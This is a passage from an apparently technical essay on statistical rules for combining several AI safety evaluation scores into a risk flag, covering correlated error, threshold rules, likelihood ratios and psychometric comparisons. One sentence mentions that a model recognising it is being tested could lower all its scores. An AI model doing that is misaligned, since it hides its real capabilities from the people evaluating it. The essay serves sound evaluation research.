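The formula comes from adding the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between different scores, then dividing by n². At r = 0 it reduces to 1/n, so the mean of six scores has a standard deviation of √(1/6) = 0.41, because the random errors largely cancel. At r = 0.5 the standard deviation is 0.76, about the same as for the mean of 1.7 independent evaluations.

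Averaging more evaluations reduces the noise specific to each one but not the error they share. If each score has a variance of 1 and each pair of scores has correlation r, the variance of the average approaches r as the number of evaluations grows. At r = 0.5, the standard deviation therefore can't fall below √0.5 ≈ 0.71. It is 0.76 with six evaluations and 0.72 with twenty.

A developer who wrongly assumes independence will therefore make different mistakes under the two rules. Suppose the developer has six evaluations and wants 5% false alarms. Under independence, the any-threshold rule needs a threshold of 2.39 for each score, and the average needs one of 1.64 × 0.41 = 0.67. If the evaluations are in fact correlated, the false-alarm rates become:

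| Correlation between evaluations | Any score ≥ 2.39 | Mean ≥ 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 19% |
| 1 | 0.85% | 25% |

If the developer ignores a correlation of r = 0.5 between evaluations, the thresholds for the any-threshold rule will be slightly too high. The developer could lower each one to about 2.29 and still have 5% false alarms. For the average, the threshold will be too low, at 0.67 instead of 1.26, which nearly quadruples the false alarms.

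Errors shared between evaluations weaken the case for averaging scores to reduce noise. Averaging works well if the noise comes from chance variation in each evaluation, such as from a small number of test items. If most of the noise comes from a shared grader or shared software, the average of six scores is almost as unreliable as one score, though it may look more trustworthy because it combines six numbers. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also cause shared error, by lowering every score at once.

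### Why the highest score is usually too high

When all the evaluations use the same scale and threshold, the any-threshold rule flags a system if its highest score reaches the threshold. The highest of several noisy scores tends to exceed the highest true score, even if each evaluation is right on average.

Suppose a system's true score is 0.50 on all six evaluations, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest measured score is usually one that noise has raised. The expected maximum of six independent standard normal draws is 1.27, so the highest score will be about 0.50 + 1.27 × 0.10 = 0.63 on average. With a threshold of 0.60, an any-threshold rule flags this system 65% of the time, although none of its true scores reaches the threshold. With twenty evaluations, the expected maximum is 1.87 and the highest score averages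 0.69.

Noise can't bias the highest measured score downward, because the evaluation with the highest true score has a measured score that is right on average, and the highest measured score is never below it. The upward bias is largest when the true scores are close together and almost disappears when one is far above the rest. If a system's true scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, noise of this size will almost never give one of the low-scoring evaluations the highest measured score.

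Correlation in the noise also reduces the bias, because an error shared by all six scores doesn't affect which is highest. If half the noise variance is shared, the expected excess in the example falls from 0.13 to 0.09.

The same bias affects scores that already contain a maximum, such as the worst-case view in the Systemic Risk Index, which uses the riskiest of five responses to each test item. If a model's responses vary by chance, the worst of five will be riskier than the average response even when all five wordings are equally dangerous. Using more items doesn't remove this excess, because the maximum is biased upwards on every item. Part of the gap between the index's worst-case and average figures could therefore be due to chance.

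An evaluator can check a suspiciously high score by running that evaluation again and using only the new result. If the first score was high by chance, the second will probably be lower. Averaging the two scores would keep part of the bias, because the evaluator chose to repeat the evaluation based on its high first score. Rerunning only the high scores does not correct the score of a harmful system that scored too low by chance.

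### Averaging repeated runs

Averaging repeated runs of one evaluation reduces noise without letting weakness in one area offset danger in another, because the runs all measure the same ability. Suppose a system's true scores are 0.9 on a hacking evaluation and 0.1 on three others. Averaging four runs of each evaluation gives a better estimate of each score, while averaging the four evaluations together gives about 0.3.

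Running more attempts can reduce false alarms caused by noise. Suppose the threshold is damage in 10% of attempts, and a system's true rate is 5%. In 20 attempts, the system reaches the threshold if it causes damage at least twice, which has a 26% chance of happening. In 100 attempts, it must cause damage at least ten times, and the chance falls to 2.8% because the measured rate tends to be closer to the true rate.

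The any-threshold rule is a poor way to combine repeated measurements of one quantity, whatever its merits across different harms. If the evaluator divides the same 100 attempts into five batches of 20 and flags the system when any batch reaches 10%, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.26)⁵, or about 78%. Pooling the attempts reduces it to 2.8%.

An evaluator can average the runs within each evaluation and then apply the any-threshold rule across evaluations. This reduces false alarms from random variation and still flags a system that is dangerous in only one area.

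Like other averages, an average over repeated runs keeps any error that all the runs share, such as one from a wrongly marked test item or a biased grader. If half of an evaluation's error variance comes from such fixed faults, even an unlimited number of runs leaves the standard deviation of the error at 71% of its single-run value. Reducing it further would require different items or a different grader.

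Variation between attempts can be part of the risk rather than noise. If a system succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, an attacker who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. When attackers can easily retry, this chance may measure danger better than the success rate per attempt. The evaluator would still estimate it most reliably by pooling many attempts, and would need a threshold that suits the new measure.

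### Requiring two high scores

The k-of-n rule offers a middle course. Since one false high score is much more common than two, asking for a second removes most false alarms if the evaluations are independent. With six evaluations at 5% each, the probability of no high score is 0.95⁶ = 73.5%, and the probability of exactly one is 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵ = 23.2%. That leaves 3.3% for two or more. In general:

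false-alarm rate = sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) · a^j · (1 − a)^(n − j)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j evaluations out of n. A developer who accepts an overall false-alarm rate of 5% could use this rule with a rate of about 6.3% per evaluation, which puts each threshold at 1.53 standard deviations. The any-threshold rule would need each threshold at 2.39 standard deviations to get the same overall rate.

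Correlation takes away much of this advantage. The figures below use the common-factor model with six evaluations at 5% each:

| Scores required | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 26.5% | 18.6% | 5% |
| At least 2 of 6 | 3.3% | 6.9% | 5% |
| At least 3 of 6 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 5% |

When scores are correlated at r = 0.5, requiring two high scores gives more than twice as many false alarms as it would if the scores were independent, and requiring three gives about thirteen times as many. A second high score is weaker confirmation because whatever raised the first has probably raised the second too.

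Engineers face this problem with safety trips, the automatic systems that shut down an industrial plant when sensors indicate danger. If one sensor can trigger a shutdown, every false danger reading stops production. If all the sensors must indicate danger, one stuck on a normal reading can prevent a necessary shutdown. A common compromise is to install three sensors and shut the plant down when at least two indicate danger, so that one faulty sensor can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown.

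This protection fails when one fault affects several sensors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A technician might calibrate all three wrongly, or a blocked pipe might feed the same false pressure to each of them. Suppose each sensor falsely reports danger 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, two or more of the three sensors give a false report together about 0.03% of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's false reports come from a cause that affects all three, the rate is about 0.12%, and the common cause produces most of those false shutdowns. Reducing the independent errors would then help little. Plants therefore often use sensors that work on different physical principles, and an evaluator could use different graders and independently written test items.

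The sensors in a two-of-three trip usually measure the same thing. When AI evaluations measure separate harms, a system can be dangerous with only one high score. A rule that requires two high scores would not flag that system, so a k-of-n rule fits best within a group of evaluations of the same harm.

### Measurement error in the selection of gifted pupils

Schools that select pupils for gifted programmes often have several test scores for each child and must combine them into a yes-or-no decision. In *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014) compared how the "and", "or" and "mean" rules affect the number of pupils selected, how much their abilities differ, and how accurate the selection is.

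The study's starting point was the error in a single test. It used classical test theory, in which a measured score is a true score plus random error. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true scores, so a reliability of 0.80 means that 20% of the variance is noise. A pupil counts as gifted if the true score is above the cutoff, and the school selects pupils whose measured scores are above it. McBee, Peters and Miller (2016), in *The Impact of the Nomination Stage on Gifted Program Identification*, reproduce the results:

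| Reliability | Top 10%: gifted pupils missed | Top 1%: gifted pupils missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 15.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.90 | 22.4% | 33.5% |
| 0.80 | 32.0% | 47.0% |
| 0.70 | 39.6% | 57.2% |

In this single-test setting, the same percentages also give the share of selected pupils who don't qualify. With the top 10% as the cutoff and a reliability of 0.80, that share is 32%, but the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-qualifying pupils who are selected, is only 3.6%.

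These errors come from noise alone, because the test in this model measures exactly the right ability. Even with a reliability of 0.95, which McBee, Peters and Miller consider about as good as such tests get, nearly one selection in six is wrong. The share of wrong selections rises as the cutoff becomes more extreme. That matters for safety evaluations because dangerous systems may be rare and thresholds high.

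Repeated testing would help to the extent that errors are independent. If a test has reliability ρ, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of m repeats as mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Averaging five repeats of a test with a reliability of 0.80 therefore raises the reliability to 0.95, which would reduce the share of gifted pupils missed from 32% to about 16%.

According to Lee (2021), a dissertation on creativity tests in gifted selection, McBee, Peters and Waterman ranked the "and" rule as selecting the fewest pupils, followed by the mean and then the "or" rule. The formulas above give the same order for false alarms. With six evaluations, a correlation of 0.5 and a cutoff of 1.64 for every score and for the mean, the "and" rule flags about 0.1% of harmless systems, the mean 1.6% and the "or" rule 18.6%.

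The "and" rule avoids some false alarms, but it also lets noise exclude more people who should qualify, because one unlucky score is enough to rule them out. McBee, Peters and Miller studied a common version, in which only pupils nominated by their teachers take the test. They calculated what would happen if teachers used a published rating scale that correlates 0.48 with the test. With both cutoffs at the top 10%, the two stages together would find 28% of gifted pupils, compared with 84% if every pupil took the test. The share of wrong selections would fall only from 15.7% to 10.2%. Lowering the nomination cutoff to the top half would raise the share of gifted pupils found to 71%, but many more pupils would have to be tested.

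Some real selection rules mix "and" with "or". The US state of Georgia, according to Lee, requires high scores in three of four categories, which is a k-of-n rule with k = 3. In a 2011 conference abstract, *Combining scores in multiple criteria assessment*, Pan, Peters and McBee report that a scheme based on Georgia's law "may perform poorly" in simulation and that they had found better alternatives. Many such schemes include a creativity test, whose scores often correlate only weakly with the others. Weak correlation makes it hard for a pupil to score highly on everything, so an "and" rule misses more pupils and an "or" rule selects more.

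*How You Identify Determines Who You Identify* (2026) later applied 64 hypothetical selection systems to the scores of 40,834 real pupils from 519 US elementary schools. "Or" rules selected more pupils from groups that gifted programmes usually under-represent, but the selected pupils had more varied abilities and lower average achievement. Different rules often selected markedly different pupils, even when the selected groups looked similar on average.

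Part of the effect of an "or" rule may come from selecting more pupils. Lee describes a 2018 study by Lakin in which "or" and mean rules gave more pupils from disadvantaged groups access to gifted programmes. When Lakin held programme size constant, all three rules produced similarly diverse groups.

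## At the same false-alarm rate, which rule detects more harmful systems?

The any-threshold rule detects more harmful systems when they score much higher than harmless ones on one evaluation, and the average detects more when they score slightly higher on every evaluation. In the two examples below, the better rule's detection rate is about 40 percentage points higher.

### One large rise or six small ones

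A developer again runs six independent evaluations. Harmless systems' scores on each are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the mean of the six scores has a standard deviation of 0.41. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the any-threshold rule flags a system if any score exceeds 2.39, and the averaging rule flags it if the mean exceeds 0.67.

Suppose first that harmful systems score 3 points higher on one evaluation, and that the developer doesn't know which. The any-threshold rule misses such a system only if all six scores stay below 2.39:

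- The raised score, which now averages 3, stays below 2.39 with probability Φ(2.39 − 3) = 27%.
- The other five scores all stay below 2.39 with probability 0.9915⁵ = 96%.
- All six therefore stay below it with probability 0.27 × 0.96 = 26%, and the rule detects the other 74%.

The average detects far fewer harmful systems. A rise of 3 on one evaluation raises the mean by only 3/6 = 0.5, which leaves it 0.17 short of the threshold. That gap is 0.42 standard deviations of the mean, so noise pushes the mean over the threshold in 34% of cases.

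The result reverses if harmful systems score 1 point higher on all six evaluations. Each score then stays below 2.39 with probability Φ(2.39 − 1) = 91.7%, and all six do with probability 0.917⁶ = 60%, so the any-threshold rule detects 40%. The mean also rises by 1 point, which puts it 0.33, or 0.80 standard deviations, above its threshold, so the average detects 79%.

A danger could also raise two or three of the scores. The table below varies how many scores rise but keeps the sum of the squared rises at 9. This makes every row equally hard in one sense, because a rule designed for that row's exact pattern of rises would detect 91% of harmful systems.

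| Scores that rise | Rise in each | Any-threshold rule detects | Average detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 74% | 34% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 65% | 53% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 60% | 68% |
| 6 | 1.22 | 54% | 91% |

The average detects more harmful systems than the any-threshold rule when at least three of the six scores rise. Its detection rate also varies much more, from 34% to 91%, so averaging is riskier for a developer who doesn't know how a danger would show up in the scores.

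### The same comparison with correlated evaluations

Correlation between evaluations lowers the detection rate of the average rule most. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.76, and the threshold has to rise to 1.26 to keep the same false-alarm rate. If harmful systems score 3 higher on one evaluation, their expected mean is 0.99 standard deviations below the threshold, and the rule detects 16% of them. If they score 1 higher on all six, their expected mean is 0.34 standard deviations below it, and the rule detects 37%.

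The threshold for the any-threshold rule falls slightly, to 2.29. With the common-factor model and δᵢ for the rise on evaluation i, its detection rate is:

detection rate = 1 − ∫ φ(c) · ∏ Φ((t − δᵢ − √r · c) / √(1 − r)) dc

| Harm shows as | Correlation | Any-threshold rule detects | Average detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise of 3 on one evaluation | 0 | 74% | 34% |
| A rise of 3 on one evaluation | 0.5 | 76% | 16% |
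| A rise of 1 on all six | 0 | 40% | 79% |
| A rise of 1 on all six | 0.5 | 32% | 37% |

When all six scores rise together, the average's lead shrinks from 39 points to 5. A harmless system with a high common factor, such as strong general ability, looks much like a harmful one whose scores have all gone up. The average is the best possible rule for this pattern, so no other rule based on the same scores would detect more than 37% of harmful systems.

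A large rise on one evaluation is easier to recognise because the other scores show how much of it the common factor could explain. If the developer knew which evaluation to watch, the best rule would be to take that score and subtract five sixths of the mean of the other five. This rule would detect 99% of harmful systems. It treats a score of 2.5 as more suspicious if the others average 0 than if they average 2. Under an averaging rule, by contrast, low scores on the other evaluations make a system look safer.

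### What happens with very many scores

Statisticians have studied the same choice in genetics, where a researcher may test hundreds of thousands of variants and expect only a few to matter. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares two tests for whether any of p scores has shifted. One adds up the squares of all the scores, and the other uses only the score furthest from zero.

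As the number of scores, p, grows, the sum of squares is close to the best possible test if at least about √p scores shift, and the maximum is best if no more than about p^(1/4) do. With 10,000 scores, these limits are 100 and 10. If only one score shifts, reliable detection requires a shift on the order of p^(1/4) = 10 with the sum of squares and √p = 100 with a plain average, but only about √(2 ln p) = 4.3 with the maximum. The average does worse than the sum of squares because it doesn't magnify large values.

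If between 10 and 100 of the 10,000 scores shift, both tests can miss a signal that a method called higher criticism detects. Higher criticism checks at many thresholds whether more scores exceed the threshold than expected by chance. In this range, the very highest scores usually come from noise, and the evidence is a slight excess of moderately high scores.

These results describe what happens as p becomes very large, so they are only a rough guide for six evaluations. The tests also treat unusually low scores as signals, which a risk flag would not.

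### The best possible rule

If a developer knows how both harmful and harmless systems score, one rule is at least as good as any other at every false-alarm rate. It flags the systems with the highest likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of these scores if the system is harmful / probability of these scores if it is harmless

(For continuous scores, the probabilities are densities.) Flagging a particular combination of scores catches some harmful systems, but it also raises the false-alarm rate because harmless systems sometimes get the same scores. The likelihood ratio is the increase in the detection rate per unit increase in the false-alarm rate, so the developer should flag the combinations with the highest ratios until the false-alarm rate reaches 5%. Any other rule leaves out a combination with a higher ratio and includes one with a lower ratio, so swapping them would catch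 more harmful systems for the same number of false alarms.

This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, applied to cancer screening with several biomarkers. They show that the risk score, meaning the probability of disease given all the marker results, has the highest possible ROC curve at every point. The risk score ranks patients in the same order as the likelihood ratio because, with b for the base rate:

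risk / (1 − risk) = likelihood ratio × b / (1 − b)

A different base rate changes every system's risk but not how the systems rank by risk. The argument also doesn't require deciding how bad a missed case or a false alarm is.

The two simple rules turn out to be special cases. For one normally distributed score s, a rise of δ gives a likelihood ratio of exp(δs − δ²/2). If all n independent scores rise by δ, the ratios multiply:

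likelihood ratio = exp(δ · (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) − nδ²/2)

This formula depends on the scores only through their sum, so the best possible rule compares the sum, or the average, with a threshold. If the rises differ, the rule should weight each score in proportion to its rise.

If only one score rises, and each is equally likely to be the one, the likelihood ratio is an average over the possibilities:

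likelihood ratio = (1/n) · Σ exp(δsᵢ − δ²/2)

The exponential makes the highest score dominate when δ is large. In an invented example with six evaluations, System D scores 3 on one and 0 on the rest, and System E scores 1 on all six.

| System | Mean | Highest score | Likelihood ratio if one unknown score rises by 3 | Likelihood ratio if all six rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
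| E | 1.0 | 1 | 0.22 | 20 |

For D, with δ = 3, the high score contributes e^4.5 ≈ 90 to the sum and each of the others about 0.01, so the ratio is about 90/6 = 15. The any-threshold rule flags only D, and the average flags only E. A developer who thinks the two kinds of harm are equally common among harmful systems can average the two likelihood ratios, which gives 8 for D and 10 for E, so both systems look suspicious.

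### Why an average can hide a critical score

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that no choice of positive weights stops low scores elsewhere from offsetting a high score on a critical evaluation. A low enough threshold on the weighted average would still catch a single high score, but it would also flag some systems whose scores are all low. Suppose that a score of 0.8 on any one of n evaluations should always trigger the flag, even if the others are all 0. The threshold then can't exceed 0.8 times the smallest weight. Because the weights sum to 1, the smallest is at most 1/n, so with four evaluations the threshold can't exceed 0.2. The rule would then also flag a system that scored 0.2 on everything.

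### The case for simple equal weights

Developers rarely know how harmful systems score, so they usually can't calculate the likelihood ratio. They could estimate the best weights from past cases, but Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that equal weights often predict better when data are scarce. He compares the two approaches in several psychological studies. The last two columns below show correlations between predictions and outcomes. The estimated weights were tested on cases that had not been used to fit them.

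| Predicted outcome | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois psychology students | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon psychology students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Estimated weights beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 cases per predictor. The Illinois study had nine per predictor. The Oregon study had 37, but its weights came from half the sample, or about 18 per predictor. These results fit Dawes's rule of thumb that estimated weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to beat equal ones. For six evaluations, that means 90 to 120 AI systems with known outcomes, and probably more if only a few of them caused harm.

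Equal weights do well because moderately wrong weights make little difference. In Dawes's example, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 even if X and Y are unrelated. Detection rates are also similar. If a danger raises three of six independent scores by 1.5 and the other three by 0.5, the plain average detects 79% of harmful systems and perfect weights detect 86%. A developer with few past cases could easily lose those seven percentage points by estimating the weights badly. Equal weights do much worse when all the evidence is in one score. In the earlier example, the average detected 34% of harmful systems, while a rule designed for that score would have detected 91%.

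Dawes also requires that the scores be on a standard scale, and that someone know that a higher score on each one predicts more of the outcome, whatever the other scores are. His evidence favours equal weights over estimated weights and expert judgement, but he did not compare equal weights with an any-threshold rule. He defends correlation as a measure partly because most social choices, such as admitting students, involve picking the best candidates from a group. A risk flag serves a different purpose, since all the systems in a group could be safe, or all of them dangerous.

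According to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019), Wainer claimed in the 1970s that equal weights help in almost any circumstance, while Pruzek and Frederick thought they help only in very limited ones. In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), a study of combining forecasts, estimated weights beat equal weights in simulations even with few observations, but showed no clear or consistent advantage on real data. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, explain that equal weights do better when the error in estimating the weights is larger than the true differences between them. They add that this alone does not show that simple rules will keep working when conditions change.

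Weights can be poor even when there is plenty of data. Pepe, Cai and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Predictors for Classification Using the Area Under the ROC Curve*, combined pairs of protein markers from 167 men with prostate cancer and 81 without. For some pairs, weights from logistic regression, the usual method, gave a combined score that separated the groups less well than one marker alone, because the regression's assumptions did not hold for those markers. In a simulation where the assumptions did hold, 50 patients and 50 controls were enough to get almost the best possible result from two markers.

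### Rules in between

Requiring two high scores, a compromise, does badly in both examples with independent evaluations. With a threshold of 1.53, the rule "at least two of six" has a 5% false-alarm rate. It detects 26% of harmful systems when one score rises by 3 and 57% when all six rise by 1, compared with 34% and 79% for the average. When the danger affects only one evaluation, the two-of-six rule usually flags the system only if a second score is high by chance.

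Another option is to treat each score as if it were the probability of a separate harm, and calculate the probability that at least one harm occurs:

combined score = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, use this formula to combine four kinds of social harm in language models' answers: bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Applied to the three systems from the beginning, it gives:

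| System | Scores | Mean | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 1 − 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.93 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94 |
| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.60 |

A threshold of 0.8 on the combined score would flag both A and B and pass C. The combined score is never below the highest single score, so low scores can't cancel a high one. But low scores accumulate. A system that scored 0.1 on each of 20 evaluations would get 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, so the threshold has to change with the number of evaluations. Abhishek and colleagues warn that their scores are not calibrated probabilities and that the formula's assumption of independence is only an approximation.

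To combine the scores of three AI judges, SHARP uses a different formula, which lies between the mean and the maximum:

combined score = τ · ln((1/n) · Σ exp(sᵢ/τ))

A large τ brings the result close to the mean, and a small τ brings it close to the maximum. With SHARP's value of τ = 0.2, system A would score 0.63 and system B 0.50. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, this formula is the best possible rule for detecting harm that raises one unknown score by 1/τ, because it equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that harm, apart from a constant and a change of scale.

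A third approach flags a system if either its average score or any single score is high enough. With six independent evaluations, the developer can allow a 2.5% false-alarm rate for the average and 2.5% for the single-score check as a whole, which keeps the total at or below 5%. The threshold is then 0.80 for the mean and 2.63 for each single score. This rule detects at least 65% of harmful systems when one score rises by 3 and at least 68% when all six rise by 1. These rates are about ten percentage points below those of the better simple rule in each case, but well above the worse simple rule's 34% and 40%, respectively.

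The override has to apply to the final verdict. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) grades systems from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions. If the scale is reversed so that 4 is the worst grade, a system whose rate of unsafe actions is 20% or more automatically gets a 4 for safety. The paper reports the eight grades separately but allows a weighted summary for a specific decision. With equal weights, a system with a 4 for safety and 0 for everything else would average only 0.5, so the override would have little effect on the summary.

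*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* applies its overrides to the verdict and makes them stricter. A system must have a high enough average, and the evaluator must also show, allowing for sampling error, that each critical error rate is below its limit. If a system makes no errors in 100 independent attempts, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. An evaluator would need about 2,995 attempts without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

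### How much the choice matters on real models

Some comparisons of real models suggest that the method of combining scores has little effect on how the models rank. SHARP ranks 11 models by their average risk over 901 prompts and by their average risk on the worst 5% of prompts. The rankings differ only in that two neighbouring models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, swap places. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark of risks specific to Korean culture, uses two AI judges to decide whether an attack on a model has succeeded. On one of its two test sets, the average success rate for 12 models is 30.9% if either judge's verdict is enough and 13.8% if both must agree, but the most and least vulnerable models stay the same. However, Emmerson and colleagues found that switching from the average to the worst case can change the order of models as well as their ratings.

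Two rules can rank systems in the same order and still flag different ones. With a fixed limit of 20%, a model with the average success rate in *KSAFE-MM* would fail under the "either" rule and pass under the "both" rule. The three studies also combine prompts or judges within one evaluation, where results tend to rise and fall together. Scores for separate dangers could differ more. None of the studies checked its rankings against later harm.

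### Matching the rule to the kind of harm

Separate dangers, such as help with a chemical weapon and an attack on a power grid, will often raise only one score each, which favours the any-threshold rule. The average should detect more harmful systems when the danger comes from one underlying tendency, such as a willingness to deceive users, because that should raise every score somewhat. This advantage depends on the evaluations not sharing too much error.

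Many sets of evaluations include several tests for each of several dangers. A developer can then average the tests for each danger and apply the any-threshold rule to those averages. For example, six independent evaluations might form three pairs, each covering one danger, and a harmful system might score 2 points higher on both tests in one pair. With false alarms at 5%, the plain average detects 50% of such systems and the any-threshold rule detects 59%. Applying the any-threshold rule to the pair averages detects 77%, because averaging within pairs reduces noise without letting low scores on one danger offset high scores on another.

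Neither the any-threshold rule nor the average suits a harm that requires several abilities at once. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a system's scores are its chances of completing each one. A system with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher maximum and a higher mean than a system that scores 0.6 on every step. But if the steps are independent, the first system completes the whole attack 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 7% of the time, and the second does so 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time. The lowest score matters most here, so the "and" rule, or the product of the scores, works better.

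A developer can also combine "and" with "or". *Combining biomarkers to detect disease with application to prostate cancer* studies such combinations for blood tests, where doctors wanted a second marker to reduce the false alarms from the standard one. A developer might flag any AI system that scores high on hacking, or on both weapon design and laboratory guidance. If the three evaluations are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, this rule wrongly flags 1 − (1 − 0.05²)(1 − 0.05) = 5.2% of harmless systems. Flagging a high score on any of the three would wrongly flag 14.3%.

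## What does the correlation of one evaluation with harm show?

A developer may know each evaluation's correlation with harm without knowing how harmful systems score across the whole set of evaluations. The correlation shows whether systems with higher scores have tended to cause more harm. It doesn't show how many harmful systems a flag based on that evaluation would catch, or what the evaluation would add when combined with others.

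### Three weak evaluations, one strong flag

Suppose that 30 of 100 systems are harmful and a developer runs three evaluations. Each gives a high score to ten harmful systems and three harmless ones, and no system gets a high score on more than one evaluation. When both the result and the outcome are yes-or-no, the correlation is:

correlation = (a·d − b·c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a and b are the numbers of harmful and harmless systems with a high score, and c and d are the same counts for systems without one. For each evaluation, a = 10, b = 3, c = 20 and d = 67, which gives a correlation of 0.40. Each evaluation alone misses 20 of the 30 harmful systems.

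The any-threshold rule catches all 30 harmful systems, with nine false alarms, and its flag correlates with harm at 0.82. Part of the gain comes from flagging more systems, which also raises the false-alarm rate from 4% to 13%. But if the developer used one evaluation and flagged extra systems at random until there were nine false alarms, the flag would catch only about 12 of the 30.

The rest of the gain comes from the fact that the evaluations catch different systems. The table keeps every evaluation's correlation at 0.40 and changes only how much the high scores overlap:

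| Where the three evaluations' high scores fall | Harmful systems caught | False alarms | Correlation of the any-threshold flag with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same systems | 10 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Independently, among harmful and among harmless systems | about 21 | about 9 | 0.58 |
| All on different systems | 30 | 9 | 0.82 |

A developer who sees only the three correlations of 0.40 can't tell which row applies, so dropping an evaluation because its correlation is weak could be a mistake. It may be the only one that detects a particular group of harmful systems.

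Counting the high scores does equally well in the original example, because a count of at least one picks out the same 39 systems.

Averaging the raw scores can do worse. Suppose each system with a high score gets 0.9 on that evaluation and 0.1 on the other two, for an average of 0.37. If 20 of the remaining harmless systems score 0.4 on all three evaluations, any threshold on the average that flags all 30 harmful systems also flags those 20. This raises the number of false alarms from 9 to at least 29.

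### Strong associations that classify poorly

Medical researchers often describe a marker by its odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with a disease divided by the odds among people without it. *Limitations of the odds ratio* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2004) shows that a marker with an odds ratio of 3 detects only 25% of cases if it raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy people.

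A false-alarm rate of 10% means that the odds of a positive result among healthy people are 1 to 9. With an odds ratio of 3, the odds among the sick are 1 to 3, so the test detects 25% of cases. Detecting 80% of cases at the same false-alarm rate would require odds of 4 to 1 among the sick, which is an odds ratio of 36.

Correlations can mislead in the same way. The next table assumes that half of all systems are harmful and that the scores of harmful and harmless systems follow normal distributions with the same spread. The threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate.

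| Correlation between score and harm | Harmful systems detected |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.7 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 99% |

A correlation of 0.5 between an evaluation's scores and harm would be good evidence that the two are related. But if the evaluation were used as a flag with few false alarms, it would miss more than two thirds of harmful systems.

### What distorts a correlation

**Noise** in the score usually weakens its correlation with harm. With reliability again meaning the share of variance that isn't noise, the classical formula is:

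measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome measure)

If the true correlation is 0.60 and both reliabilities are 0.70, the measured correlation is 0.42. A developer might then reject an evaluation that only needs more test items. Shared error can instead raise the measured correlation. If the same language model grades both the evaluation and the later behaviour, its grading biases can produce a correlation even when the two are unrelated.

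**A narrow range of systems** also weakens the correlation. If the systems in a study vary less in their scores than systems in general, and k is the ratio of the two standard deviations, the correlation falls from r to:

k·r / √(1 − r² + k²·r²)

By the standard formula for range restriction, a correlation of 0.60 between an evaluation score and harm falls to 0.35 when the scores have half their usual spread. Release decisions can narrow the spread. If developers hold back every system with a high score, nobody observes what those systems would have done, and the correlation has to be calculated from systems that all looked fairly safe.

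An evaluation's correlation with harm is lower when harm is rare, even if the evaluation separates harmful from harmless systems just as well. An evaluation that detects 62% of harmful systems with a 5% false alarm rate has a correlation of 0.70 if half of all systems are harmful, 0.51 if 10% are, and 0.19 if 1% are. This makes it hard to compare the correlations of evaluations tested on groups with different base rates of harm.

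**A correlation across only a few systems** is unstable. Even if two measures are unrelated, a random sample of seven systems will show a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about a quarter of the time. With 18 systems, that happens about 3% of the time.

General capability can make an evaluation score correlate with harm because it affects both. Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.8 with the score and 0.7 with harm. If nothing else connects the score to harm, their correlation will be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The evaluation would then predict harm, but perhaps no better than a general knowledge test would.

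A partial correlation measures how strongly an evaluation score and harm are related after removing the part of each that capability predicts. This adjustment can remove too much, because capability may itself contribute to the harm. For example, a model that is good at programming is more useful to a hacker, and adjusting for capability removes that real danger from the estimate along with the confounding.

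### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Several of these distortions appear in a July 2026 study of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers:

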